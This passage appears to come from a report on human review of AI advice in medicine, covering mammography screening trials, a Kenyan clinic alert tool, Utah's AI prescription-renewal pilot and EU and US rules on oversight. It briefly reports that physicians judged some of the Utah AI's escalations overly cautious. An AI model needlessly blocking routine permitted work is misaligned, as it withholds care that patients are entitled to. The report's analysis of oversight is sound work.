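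The trial did not measure how much second readers added at each score, and the AI's marks may have changed that amount. But the gap is so wide that the assumption would have to be badly wrong to reverse the conclusion. The AI could concentrate the second readings so well because 85 percent of the cancers were in 7 percent of the examinations. Errors were far less concentrated in most of the stored-case tests of confidence scores.

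### An alert that one radiologist can reject

The German study, PRAIM, kept two readers for everyone. It involved 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 screening sites. For each examination, a radiologist could choose to use a viewer that included an AI system called Vara. The AI group included every examination where at least one of the two radiologists used this viewer.

The AI tagged examinations "normal" if it rated them highly unsuspicious, which was 57 percent of the total. The tag did not remove a reader or stop anyone from raising a concern. If the AI rated an examination highly suspicious, it showed nothing until the radiologist had finished. If the radiologist judged that examination unsuspicious, an alert called the safety net showed the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert.

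This commit-first design avoids needless interruptions because no alert appears when the radiologist and the AI agree. The alert appeared in 2,233 of the 260,739 examinations in the AI group. Radiologists rejected 1,156 of these alerts and accepted the other 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

Those 204 cancers can't all be counted as extra, because a second radiologist also read each examination and might have found them anyway. The published figures also don't show how many of the rejected alerts were correct. The radiologist whose reading the alert contradicted could dismiss it, which is a weakness if that radiologist is confident and wrong. In the Swedish and German studies described next, cases with high scores went to other people.

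After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 5.7 to 30.8). The recall rate was 2.5 percent lower in the AI group (interval, 6.5 percent lower to 1.7 percent higher). More than half of the extra cancers were confined to the milk ducts, so overdiagnosis is a greater concern here than in MASAI.

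Before adjustment, there were 6.4 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 6.0 in the comparison group, an increase of about 8 percent, and the AI group had more recalls rather than fewer. Radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer, and the AI group had a larger share of examinations that the AI tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues weighted the results to correct for this and for differences between radiologists, and the findings held up in several further checks. Even so, more than half of the reported gain comes from the correction, which would not have been necessary in a randomised trial.

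Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with the normal tag and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. The tagged images were probably easier to read, but the tag may also have encouraged radiologists to hurry. The researchers could not measure reading times in the control group, so they cannot tell these explanations apart. Radiologists still sent 8,032 tagged examinations in the AI group to a consensus conference and found 20 cancers among them.

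### AI as a third reader

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, came closer to adding a check when the AI's score passed a cut-off. Two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the score was above the cut-off, the case went to a consensus discussion even if both radiologists had found nothing. In that discussion, two radiologists with access to the AI's findings decided whether to recall the woman, and they could overrule the AI.

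The radiologists and the AI all read the same examinations, so the researchers could compare different combinations of readers. Hernström and colleagues report that AI with one radiologist found 4 or 5 percent more cancers than two radiologists. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports that replacing one radiologist with AI also reduced false positives. Cases that either the radiologist or the AI flagged still went to a consensus discussion, so these results do not show that one person could do all the work.

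Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, tested a similar design on 15,356 women in Germany. They used Transpara, which the manufacturer said had the same algorithm as in MASAI. Two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. Examinations with an AI score of 10 went to a consensus conference, where both readers and a programme director could see the AI's findings.

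| | Two radiologists | Two radiologists and AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases discussed at the conference | 1,403 | 2,264 | 861 more |
| Women recalled | 689 | 838 | 149 more |
| Cancers found | 105 | 115 | 10 more |

The AI raised cancer detection by 9.5 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 4.7 to 16.8). For each extra cancer found, there were about 86 more conference discussions and 14 more false alarms. Nine of the ten extra cancers were invasive, and all nine were of a type that usually grows slowly, so the benefit to the women could be smaller than the 9.5 percent increase suggests.

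This is a much worse trade-off than in MASAI, where 76 extra cancers came with 7 extra false positives. One likely reason is that MASAI removed a reader from most examinations, while Lehnen and colleagues added a reader without removing any. Each reader raises some false alarms, so having fewer readers probably offset the extra false alarms from the AI. Swedish radiologists also generally recall fewer women, and the German study was small, with only ten extra cancers.

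The German figures also allow a rough estimate of how often two radiologists miss the same cancer. The average radiologist found 88 of the 115 cancers, missing 23.5 percent. If their misses were independent, two radiologists would both miss 5.5 percent, or about 6 cancers. Both actually missed 10, which implies a correlation of about 0.2. The true correlation must be somewhat higher, because nobody could count the cancers that both radiologists and the AI missed. The simulation of independent double checks by nurses implied a correlation of about 0.5.

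The AI found 102 cancers by itself, three fewer than the two radiologists together. It was still useful to them because it missed different ones. The radiologists found all 13 of the cancers that it missed, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative. The AI gave one of those a score of only 2. Under MASAI's rule, a single radiologist would have read that examination, knowing that the AI had rated it low-risk.

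Different cut-offs for different types of finding might have worked better. None of the score-10 examinations that the AI had flagged only for faint calcium deposits was cancer, while the AI had marked six of the seven invasive cancers with a score of 9 as masses. Lehnen and colleagues calculated that swapping these two groups would have raised the AI's own detection from 102 to 107 cancers and the number of cases it sent to the conference from 1,223 to 1,759. They chose this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a test on new cases.

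Lehnen and colleagues describe a study by Ng and colleagues in which a single extra radiologist, rather than the conference, reviewed the cases that the AI flagged after both readers had cleared them. Detection rose by 7 percent. This arrangement is the opposite of a dual signature, because one person could reverse a decision that two colleagues had agreed on.

### No reader at all

AITIC, a recent trial in Córdoba, Spain, went further than MASAI. The AI labelled low-risk examinations as normal without any radiologist reading them, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. The trial's CenterWatch entry, *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)*, gives a Transpara score above 7 as the cut-off for radiologist reading. The trial included 31,000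 women, according to *AITIC Study Confirms AI Readiness for Routine Breast Screening*, a post on RT Medical's company blog.

AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that cancer detection rose by 15 percent and recalls rose by nearly as much. Radiologists did not read two-thirds of the examinations, so nobody could overrule the AI on those.

The MASAI trial gives an idea of how many cancers could be missed if no person read the low-scoring examinations. In its first 80,033 women, single readers found 6 of the AI group's 244 cancers among the 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7. Without those readings, the programme would have missed about 2.5 percent of the cancers it found. Using AI on the other examinations could more than offset that loss, but a hospital would still have to decide whether it could defend missing a cancer on an examination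 that no person had read.

| Study | What a high score leads to | What a low score leads to | When radiologists see the AI's result | Who can overrule whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | A second reader | One reader | Score from the start, marks after a first look | Radiologists can overrule the AI |
| PRAIM | An alert, if the reader has found nothing | A "normal" tag, still two readers | Tag from the start, alert after reading | The reader can reject the alert; a conference settles any suspicion |
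| ScreenTrustCAD | A consensus discussion | No extra review | At the discussion | Two radiologists can overrule the AI |
| Lehnen and colleagues | A consensus conference | No extra review | At the conference | The conference can overrule the AI |
| AITIC | Two readers | No reader | While reading | Nobody reviews low-risk cases |

Some of these studies deserve more weight than others. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) combined results published up to the end of 2025. In five studies without random assignment, including PRAIM, detection with AI was 1.22 times as high as without it (95 percent confidence interval, 1.08 to 1.37). In three randomised or paired trials, the ratio was 1.13 (0.83 to 1.55). Ciurescu and colleagues point out that hidden differences between groups would produce this pattern of clearer gains in weaker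 designs. As of January 2026, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening with results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. The trial involved one AI system, one make of mammography machine and 16 mostly experienced radiologists.

### The same score after an update

A programme that copies MASAI's cut-off may not get MASAI's results, because a score of 10 can mean different things in different places and software versions. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of Transpara on 117,709 stored examinations from Norway. Version 1.7 gave a score of 10 to 87.1 percent of the 737 screen-detected cancers, while version 2.1 gave it to 93.5 percent.

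| Examinations | Transpara version | Share with a score of 10 | Cancers found by screening per 100 of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, first 80,033 women | 1.7 | 7.2% | 7.2 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 1.7 | 8.0% | 8.3 |
| Larsen and colleagues | 1.7 | 10.2% | 5.4 |
| Larsen and colleagues | 2.1 | 10.7% | 5.5 |

The share of examinations that would go to two readers varied from 7 to 10 percent, even with version 1.7 in every case. A programme that planned its staffing on MASAI's figure could need over 40 percent more second readings than expected. The populations, machines and readers differed, so the table cannot show which of these caused the variation.

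In Norway, the update made the cut-off better at selecting cancers that radiologists can find. Under MASAI's rule, the new version would send 47 more of those cancers to two readers and require about 640 more second readings. The benefit would be larger under a rule like AITIC's, where no radiologist would have seen the cancers that scored 7 or lower. There were 32 of these among the 737 cancers with version 1.7 and 10 with version 2.1.

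Individual scores changed in both directions, which the averages don't show. Of the cancers found at screening, 58 moved up to a score of 10 and 11 moved down from it. For three of those 11, both radiologists had independently rated the images as at least moderately suspicious. Among 200 interval cancers, the share with a score of 10 was nearly the same in both versions (45.0 and 44.5 percent), but 23 had moved up to 10 and 24 had moved down from it, so almost a quarter would have been handled differently.

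In 23 of the 58 cancers that moved up, one radiologist had seen nothing wrong and the other had flagged something suspicious. With the old version and MASAI's rule, only one of the two would have read each of these examinations. If that radiologist had been chosen at random, about half of these cancers could have been missed, though the AI's marks might have helped the radiologist find some of them.

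The new version also gave a score of 10 to more of the 3,071 women whom the Norwegian programme had recalled unnecessarily, 31.4 percent compared with 25.2 percent under the old version. Women with that score would have two readers looking at images that had already led radiologists to an unnecessary recall. Larsen and colleagues worked only with stored examinations, so they could not see how radiologists would react to the new scores.

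A programme should therefore run both versions on its own stored examinations before it switches. It can compare how many cases each version would send to each tier, then examine the cancers that the two versions place in different tiers. It may have to move the cut-off to keep the number of second readings the same. Lång and colleagues plan to store the MASAI mammograms so that researchers can test later versions against the known outcomes. Such tests are already needed, because version 2.1 became available for clinical use in December 2024, more than a year before the final results for version 1.7 appeared.

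## Clinician review of AI treatment and diagnosis advice in practice

Few researchers outside breast screening have tested tiered review of AI advice with real patients. The main examples are studies of an error-alert tool in Kenyan clinics, an AI that renews prescriptions in Utah, an algorithm that prescribed a transplant drug, and software that advises on cancer treatment. They provide evidence about tiers, triggers and single reviewers, but only indirect evidence about a second signer, because none of them compared one human signature with two.

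### Green, yellow and red alerts in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship. Its AI Consult tool reverses the usual arrangement by having the AI check the clinician. When a clinician finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis or medication list, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which returns one of three colours (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*).

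- Green means no concern, and a tick appears.
- Yellow means moderate concern, and a bell appears that the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical problem, and the clinician must view and acknowledge a pop-up before continuing.

The model sets the alert colour by rating the problem's seriousness against written definitions and examples, without a confidence score or numerical cut-off. A clinician who acknowledges a red alert can leave the decision unchanged without a colleague's agreement.

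Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool, and the study covered 39,849 visits. Doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated a random sample of the visit records. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16.0 percent fewer diagnostic errors (95 percent confidence interval, 6.9 to 24.2) and 12.7 percent fewer treatment errors (6.8 to 18.3). The published figures imply that clinicians made diagnostic errors in about 29 percent of visits with the tool and 35 percent without it, and treatment errors in about 49 percent with it and 57 percent without it. These rates are rough, because two doctors rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

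Korom and colleagues also compared the tool's final colour with the doctors' ratings.

| Part of the visit | Errors when green | Errors when yellow | Errors when red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 20.5% | 35.3% | 46.2% |
| Treatment | 33.6% | 54.0% | 68.1% |
| Tests ordered | 30.7% | 32.5% | 29.4% |

The colours could help a clinic decide which diagnoses and treatments to send to a second reviewer, but they were no help with the choice of tests. A third of the treatments marked green still contained an error, so a green mark would be a poor reason to skip review.

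The pop-ups had little effect in the first month, when 35 to 40 percent of visits ended with at least one unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Some alerts arrived late or did not display reliably, so clinicians were not ignoring all of them. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians, and showed each of them how often their visits ended with an unresolved red alert compared with their colleagues'. The share of such visits fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 percent among the others. Requiring clinicians to click "acknowledge" is therefore not enough to make them act on an alert.

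### A randomised trial with patient outcomes

The 2025 study mainly measured the quality of care shown in the records. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a 2026 trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, tested whether the tool helped patients. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and analysed 9,347 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription and death.

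Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) whose clinicians had the AI tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 23 percent of the AI group and 9 percent of the other group. The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

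Clinicians with the tool again produced better records, and their treatment plans had 71 percent higher odds of getting a better rating. Some of that gain may come from fuller notes, since the tool prompts clinicians to add missing details.

A panel of family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged 91.8 percent definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2 percent at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The panel thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 71.6 percent of cases. Under-reliance was therefore a bigger problem here than over-reliance. In the trial, Penda added no incentives to follow the alerts, which may be one reason clinicians often followed them only in part.

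A second signature might be most useful when a clinician leaves a red alert unresolved, but neither study tested this. Penda has more than 1,000 visits a day, so if 20 percent ended in red and each review took five minutes, these reviews would take about 17 hours a day. Agweyu and colleagues warn that their results apply to one version of one model, and newer models may give better advice.

### Utah's staged prescription renewals

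In Utah, an AI from the telehealth company Doctronic decides whether to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions. The physician's role is meant to shrink in stages. The AI cannot start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. The state waived legal requirements that would otherwise prohibit the arrangement, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

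The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) describes how the review changes over time. In phase one, a licensed physician must approve every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. If the physician and the AI disagree, a further review scores the risk. In phase two, a clinician reviews the prescription soon after it goes out. Phase two can begin only after the AI has shown consistent safety in phase one.

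Reports differ on how many cases physicians must review first. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* says they must review 250 in each drug class before the AI handles that class by itself. Drug Topics (2026) gives the requirement as the first 250 requests that Doctronic processes. A single count for all drugs could end the review before physicians had seen more than a few renewals in some classes.

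The AI must escalate a request to a physician if the patient reports concerning symptoms, the software detects a possible drug interaction, or another safety flag appears, according to Medical Economics (2026). These triggers resemble fixed safety rules more than a confidence cut-off, and none of the reports gives one.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* covers the first five months of results. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28 percent, and the physician considered 69 percent of the escalations appropriate. The table shows these figures per 100 requests.

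| What the AI did | What the physician thought | Requests per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Renewal was appropriate | 65.5 |
| Recommended renewal | More information was needed | 6.5 |
| Escalated the case | Escalation was appropriate | 19.3 |
| Escalated the case | Escalation was overly cautious | 8.7 |

Physicians thought that about 26 in 100 requests needed more than a routine renewal, and the AI escalated about 19 of those. In phase one, the physician can hold back the other six or seven. If the AI performed the same way without prior review, those requests would go straight to the pharmacy. The patients would not necessarily be harmed, because a physician may ask for a blood test and then renew the same drug.

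The physicians based their judgments on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a kidney problem, neither the AI nor the reviewer could account for it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. Access would make the physician's review more useful, even if the AI did not change.

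Doctronic had earlier told regulators that its AI matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent-care cases. The company did that review itself and on a different task, so the figure is weak evidence of how often physicians would approve renewals.

The Utah Department of Commerce sets targets for physician agreement in a separate renewal pilot with Legion Health. The target is more than 98 percent for the first 250 decisions, which physicians review before the prescriptions go out, and more than 99 percent for the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. After that, physicians check a random sample each month. Doctronic's 91 percent agreement would fall well short of both targets if the state counted agreement the same way.

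Even with a 98 percent target, an AI with a true agreement rate of 97 percent would pass a 250-case test about one time in eight. It would almost certainly fail the test on the next 1,000 cases, but the patients would have their drugs by then, so preventing errors depends on the small first sample.

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot, but the state refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. According to News From The States, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, although outside testers had found potential weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have reported a move to phase two. The agreement published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) lasts 12 months, so the state will probably have to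 decide soon whether to extend it.

### A prescription that stands unless a physician objects

According to *The Clinician's Veto*, an algorithm in the daGOAT trial analysed laboratory data and prescribed an immune-suppressing drug for a condition in which transplanted immune cells attack the patient's body. The prescription did not need a physician's approval, but a physician could veto it. The paper's researchers know of no other published prospective trial of autonomous AI prescribing. The paper does not report how often physicians used the veto or how many prescriptions were wrong, so it cannot show whether the veto reduced errors.

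A veto and a signature have different effects when the physician is busy. Suppose a physician looks at 70 of 100 prescriptions in time and catches half of the errors in those. Under a veto rule, the other 30 go ahead unchecked, so the review stops only about 35 percent of errors. Under a signature rule, those 30 wait until the physician checks them, which may delay treatment. A hospital could use a veto where delay is more dangerous than a wrong dose, but it would need to record whether the physician opened each case, so that it could tell which prescriptions the physician had approved and which the physician had never seen.

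### When an AI checks an AI

Some designs use a second model as the extra checker. Ivashchuk and Hovornyan (2026) describe such a system for cancer care in *Prospective multi-centre evaluation of guideline-based artificial intelligence to streamline multidisciplinary tumour board*. A tumour board is a meeting where specialists, such as surgeons, radiologists and pathologists, agree on a patient's diagnosis and treatment.

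1. Language models turn the guideline, the patient's data and the doctor's question into structured summaries.
2. GPT-5.1 Thinking, an OpenAI model, drafts a recommendation from the summaries.
3. The same model gets a new prompt, with the summaries and the draft, and scores from 0 to 100 how well the draft fits the guideline and the patient.
4. If the score is at least 80 and the model finds no critical safety problem, the doctor sees the recommendation. Otherwise the software withholds it, and the doctor must revise the case and run it again.

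This is a rare example of an 80 percent cut-off in a clinical system. It follows the first trigger, because the system releases advice only when the score is high. Ivashchuk and Hovornyan do not explain why they chose 80, and they do not report how many drafts scored below it or any test of the score's calibration.

The study covered 728 patients at four cancer hospitals. One group had a tumour board only, one had AI only, one had both, and one had a single non-specialist doctor with AI. When the board and the AI disagreed, the board reconsidered the case. After six months, doctors had changed the treatment plan for 25.1 percent of patients in the board-only group, 22.8 percent in the AI-only group and 15.5 percent in the group with both.

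These results are weak evidence that the combination reduced errors. Doctors may change a correct plan because the patient gets worse, or keep a wrong plan because nobody notices the mistake. Ivashchuk and Hovornyan do not describe random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start. They included only people aged 20 to 60 with newly diagnosed cancer and no other serious illness. The design also compared whole processes, so even a real benefit could have come from the AI's advice or the second discussion rather than the 80 percent check.

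Some of the published details also conflict. The final combined count of changed diagnoses and treatment plans cannot mean patients with both changes, because it is 57 in the board-only group, where doctors changed only 51 treatment plans. It also cannot mean patients with at least one change, because it is 19 in the group with both board and AI, where doctors changed 20 treatment plans. The study collected board reports until October 2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Either another model gave some of the advice, or the AI worked on cases after the boards had met.

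The 80 percent check, which Ivashchuk and Hovornyan call independent, shares almost everything with the first step. Suppose the system handled the carboplatin case and the patient summary contained the old kidney result but not the new one. The model would draft 425 mg. The second prompt would contain the same summary, and 425 mg is the correct calculation from it, so the draft could score close to 100.

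Using the same model to draft and score a recommendation adds another problem. If the model misinterprets a guideline when drafting, it may make the same mistake when scoring. It also receives the draft before making its assessment, like the nurse who hears "5 units". A second prompt can still catch some errors, such as a recommendation that contradicts itself or a slip the model makes only occasionally, but it is least useful for errors the model makes every time.

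Using a different model as the checker would remove some of these shared weaknesses, but both models would still rely on the same summary. For a more independent check, a hospital could give a second model the original record without the first model's answer, then compare the two answers. For a drug dose, ordinary calculation software could check the arithmetic. The hospital could measure the benefit by inserting known errors, including wrong kidney results, and counting how many the checker misses.

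Letting doctors rerun a blocked case also weakens the cut-off. If a wrong recommendation has a 20 percent chance of passing on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 49 percent chance of passing within three attempts. The software should record every attempt and send a case to another clinician if it fails again.

### Checking can take as long as doing the work

Checking AI advice may take much longer than the five minutes assumed in earlier calculations. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, had three physicians review 24 AI-drafted reports on how well patients were following their treatment. The physicians changed only about 8.3 percent of the text and found no safety-critical problems. But they rated the time saved at an average of 4.79, on a scale where 5 meant the same effort as writing by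 hand. This rating came from a questionnaire, not a timed comparison, and three physicians are too few to show what most would experience.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that physicians have to check everything in a draft, however good it is, because they remain responsible for it. The software labelled cases as urgent, needing attention or stable, which helped physicians decide which case to open first but did not shorten the review. Tiers save time only if the hospital allows less checking in the lower tiers.

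Longer reviews also lower the cut-off. The earlier example, with a cut-off of 98 percent, assumed a five-minute review. Writing one of these reports by hand typically takes at least 15 minutes, and if the review takes 15 minutes too, the cut-off falls to 94 percent. A second signer who works out a dose before seeing the AI's answer saves no time by having the draft, so a hospital should allow time for the full calculation.

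Adding AI cut the tumour board's average decision time from 15.6 to 4.9 minutes but raised preparation time from 21.3 to 26.9 minutes. Those times add up to 31.8 minutes, compared with 36.9 for the board alone, a saving of about 14 percent. The published total is 29.2 minutes, a saving of 21 percent, so the size of the saving is unclear.

In the 2025 Penda study, clinicians spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it. The tool prevented an average of one treatment error in every 14 visits, so each prevented error took roughly 47 extra minutes, although that time also helped prevent other kinds of errors. In the later trial, the median consultation took 11 minutes with or without the tool. Clinicians there often followed the alerts only in part, which would have taken less time than following them fully.

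### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue sets in when people see so many warnings that they stop paying attention. Penda had this problem while developing AI Consult. Early versions raised red alerts for missing details of a patient's history that its clinicians did not normally record. In another version, acknowledging one alert caused the software to check an unfinished part of the record, which could produce another alert. Penda relaxed the rule on patient history and fixed the repeated alerts, but clinicians still complained of too many prompts. At the start of the study, 45 percent of visits with clinicians who had the tool produced a red alert on the first check of at least one part of the record. That fell to 35 percent as clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes.

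The timing of an alert also matters. Penda first considered checking each case when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to retract. The same problem could arise if a second signer rejected a treatment the oncologist had already promised the patient, so the second signature should come before that conversation whenever possible.

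Requiring a second signature for every high-confidence recommendation could create a similar overload. Before setting a cut-off, a hospital should estimate how many requests each shift would bring. It should then check whether clinicians spend less time on each review or catch fewer planted errors as requests increase.

### What a low override rate can mean

Hospitals can easily count how often clinicians reject AI advice, but the same override rate can result from very different behaviour. The table shows two invented hospitals, each with 1,000 recommendations.

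| | Good advice, careful checking | Poor advice, careless checking |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong ones that clinicians reject | 9 | 15 |
| Right ones that clinicians reject | 11 | 5 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Errors that get through | 1 | 85 |

A high override rate is just as ambiguous. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians did not follow 23 percent of red alerts at all, yet the expert panel considered nearly all the alerts appropriate. Someone looking only at the override rate might have concluded that the AI gave bad advice.

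Utah's use of agreement rates makes this problem more serious. If physicians get tired and approve renewals without reading them, the agreement rate rises and the AI moves closer to working without prior review. The state could guard against this with blind reviews, based on the full health record, of a random sample of requests that includes approved renewals.

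## Rules, liability and what clinicians say they would accept

Utah's pilot specifies which renewals a physician must review and when prior review can stop. Most other rules for medical AI are much less specific. The main ones are the European Union's AI Act, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), and a California insurance law called SB 1120. None appears to set a confidence cut-off or require a second signature on AI advice.

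| Rule | Legal force | Who has to follow it | What it expects of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk medical systems | Binding, but the oversight duties start in August 2028 for most medical devices | Developers and hospitals | Trained staff oversee the system |
| FDA guidance on decision support | Not binding; interprets a law on which software counts as a medical device | Software developers | A clinician can review the basis for the advice |
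| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Voluntary when issued in 2025 | US hospitals | The hospital tests and monitors its AI tools |
| SB 1120 | Binding since January 2025 | Health insurers in California | A licensed clinician decides whether care is medically necessary |

### The EU's two-person rule does not cover medicine

The AI Act's two-person rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. Under Article 14(5), at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, whatever the system's confidence, though EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from an association of privacy professionals, cites the rule as an example of the Act's specific requirements for certain uses. Article 14 also covers high-risk medical AI, but lawmakers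 did not extend the two-person rule to it.

Most AI medical devices count as high-risk. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that the label covers any AI device that an outside body must assess under EU device law. The main exceptions are simple devices that manufacturers can certify themselves.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Under Article 26, hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026, *The EU AI Act*). They must also monitor the system and keep its logs. Breaches of the high-risk duties can lead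 to fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

*Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) notes that Article 14 gives little detail on how to carry out this oversight. A hospital could probably comply with either one or two signatures on each chemotherapy dose. But a pharmacist with 30 seconds to check each dose would hardly have the "necessary support", however many other people signed.

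None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms that this includes medical devices. The duties begin on 2 December 2027 for a separate list of high-risk uses that includes emergency patient triage. Compliance guides written before July 2026 may give the old dates. Dennstädt and colleagues, for example, tell hospitals to be ready by August 2026.

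Some systems will stay outside the rules even after 2028. The duties apply to AI already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged. A private clinic could therefore keep using a dosing tool released in 2027 without the Act's oversight duties until the developer significantly changed its design, though EU device law would still apply.

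For now, hospitals have a duty under the Act to support their staff's AI literacy, which is weaker than the earlier duty to ensure it. The European Commission is also due to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and these could clarify when one reviewer is enough.

### What the American rules ask for

In the United States, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four legal criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes the one that matters most for signatures. The software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), published on 6 January and reissued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the criteria.

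"Independently" means something different here than it does in a double check, because the clinician can see the AI's answer before looking at the reasons for it. In the carboplatin example, software that met this criterion might show that the 425 mg dose was based on a three-week-old kidney result, which could prompt the oncologist to look for a newer one. But the criterion wouldn't require her to calculate a dose before seeing the draft.

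The National Law Review reports that the FDA will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when judging whether a clinician can really review the basis for the software's advice. Software for emergencies is therefore more likely to count as a device. The four criteria do not mention a confidence cut-off or a second signature, and they concern the software, not how a hospital organises its checks.

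The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, wrote its AI guidance with CHAI, a coalition that includes clinicians and industry. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen summarise its main requirements in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. Hospitals should set up a committee to oversee AI, test tools on local patients, keep monitoring them, report safety events and train staff. They should monitor a tool more often the closer it is to patient care. This is a kind of tiering, but it applies to whole tools, not individual recommendations. The summary includes no confidence cut-off or requirement for a second signature.

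As of December 2025, the Joint Commission had not made the guidance a condition of accreditation, and many hospitals would struggle to follow it. Palmieri and colleagues cite research finding that only 61 percent of US hospitals using AI had tested it for accuracy on their own data, and 44 percent for bias. A hospital that has not tested accuracy on its own patients has no sound basis for choosing a cut-off.

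California's SB 1120 bars insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified professional must make those decisions, taking account of the patient's history and circumstances. One such person is enough, and the law sets no confidence cut-off. It restricts only decisions that go against the patient, so an insurer could still let software approve a request.

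The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) comes closer to recommending tiered verification. In its *Proposed Policy Positions*, AMIA argues that human oversight should increase with the potential for harm, and that people should review a system's explanations and documentation instead of leaving this entirely to a second AI. It does not specify a cut-off or the number of reviewers.

### What 136 prescribers said about AI prescribing

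*The Clinician's Veto*, by LaRocco and colleagues, surveyed 136 US prescribers, three-quarters of them physicians, about AI agents that issue prescriptions without a clinician reviewing each one. A bill in Congress, H.R. 238, would allow AI to qualify as a prescriber, but the FDA had not cleared any autonomous prescribing service when the paper was written.

For refills of low-risk drugs, 23.5 percent of respondents supported the idea for patients without complex conditions and 14 percent for patients with them. For refills of high-risk drugs and all new prescriptions, at most 5 percent supported it and more than 83 percent opposed it, whether or not the patient's condition was complex.

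The survey then described an agent that stops and passes a case to a clinician when its confidence falls below a threshold, and asked how much this would affect respondents' willingness to let AI prescribe. In response, 67.4 percent chose the strongest answer, that they would not permit AI prescribing without this safeguard. Many of them may have opposed AI prescribing under any conditions, since few respondents supported it at all. The question had no option for that view, and the strongest answer was the only one that clearly fitted it. The result therefore does not show that two-thirds would permit AI prescribing with the safeguard.

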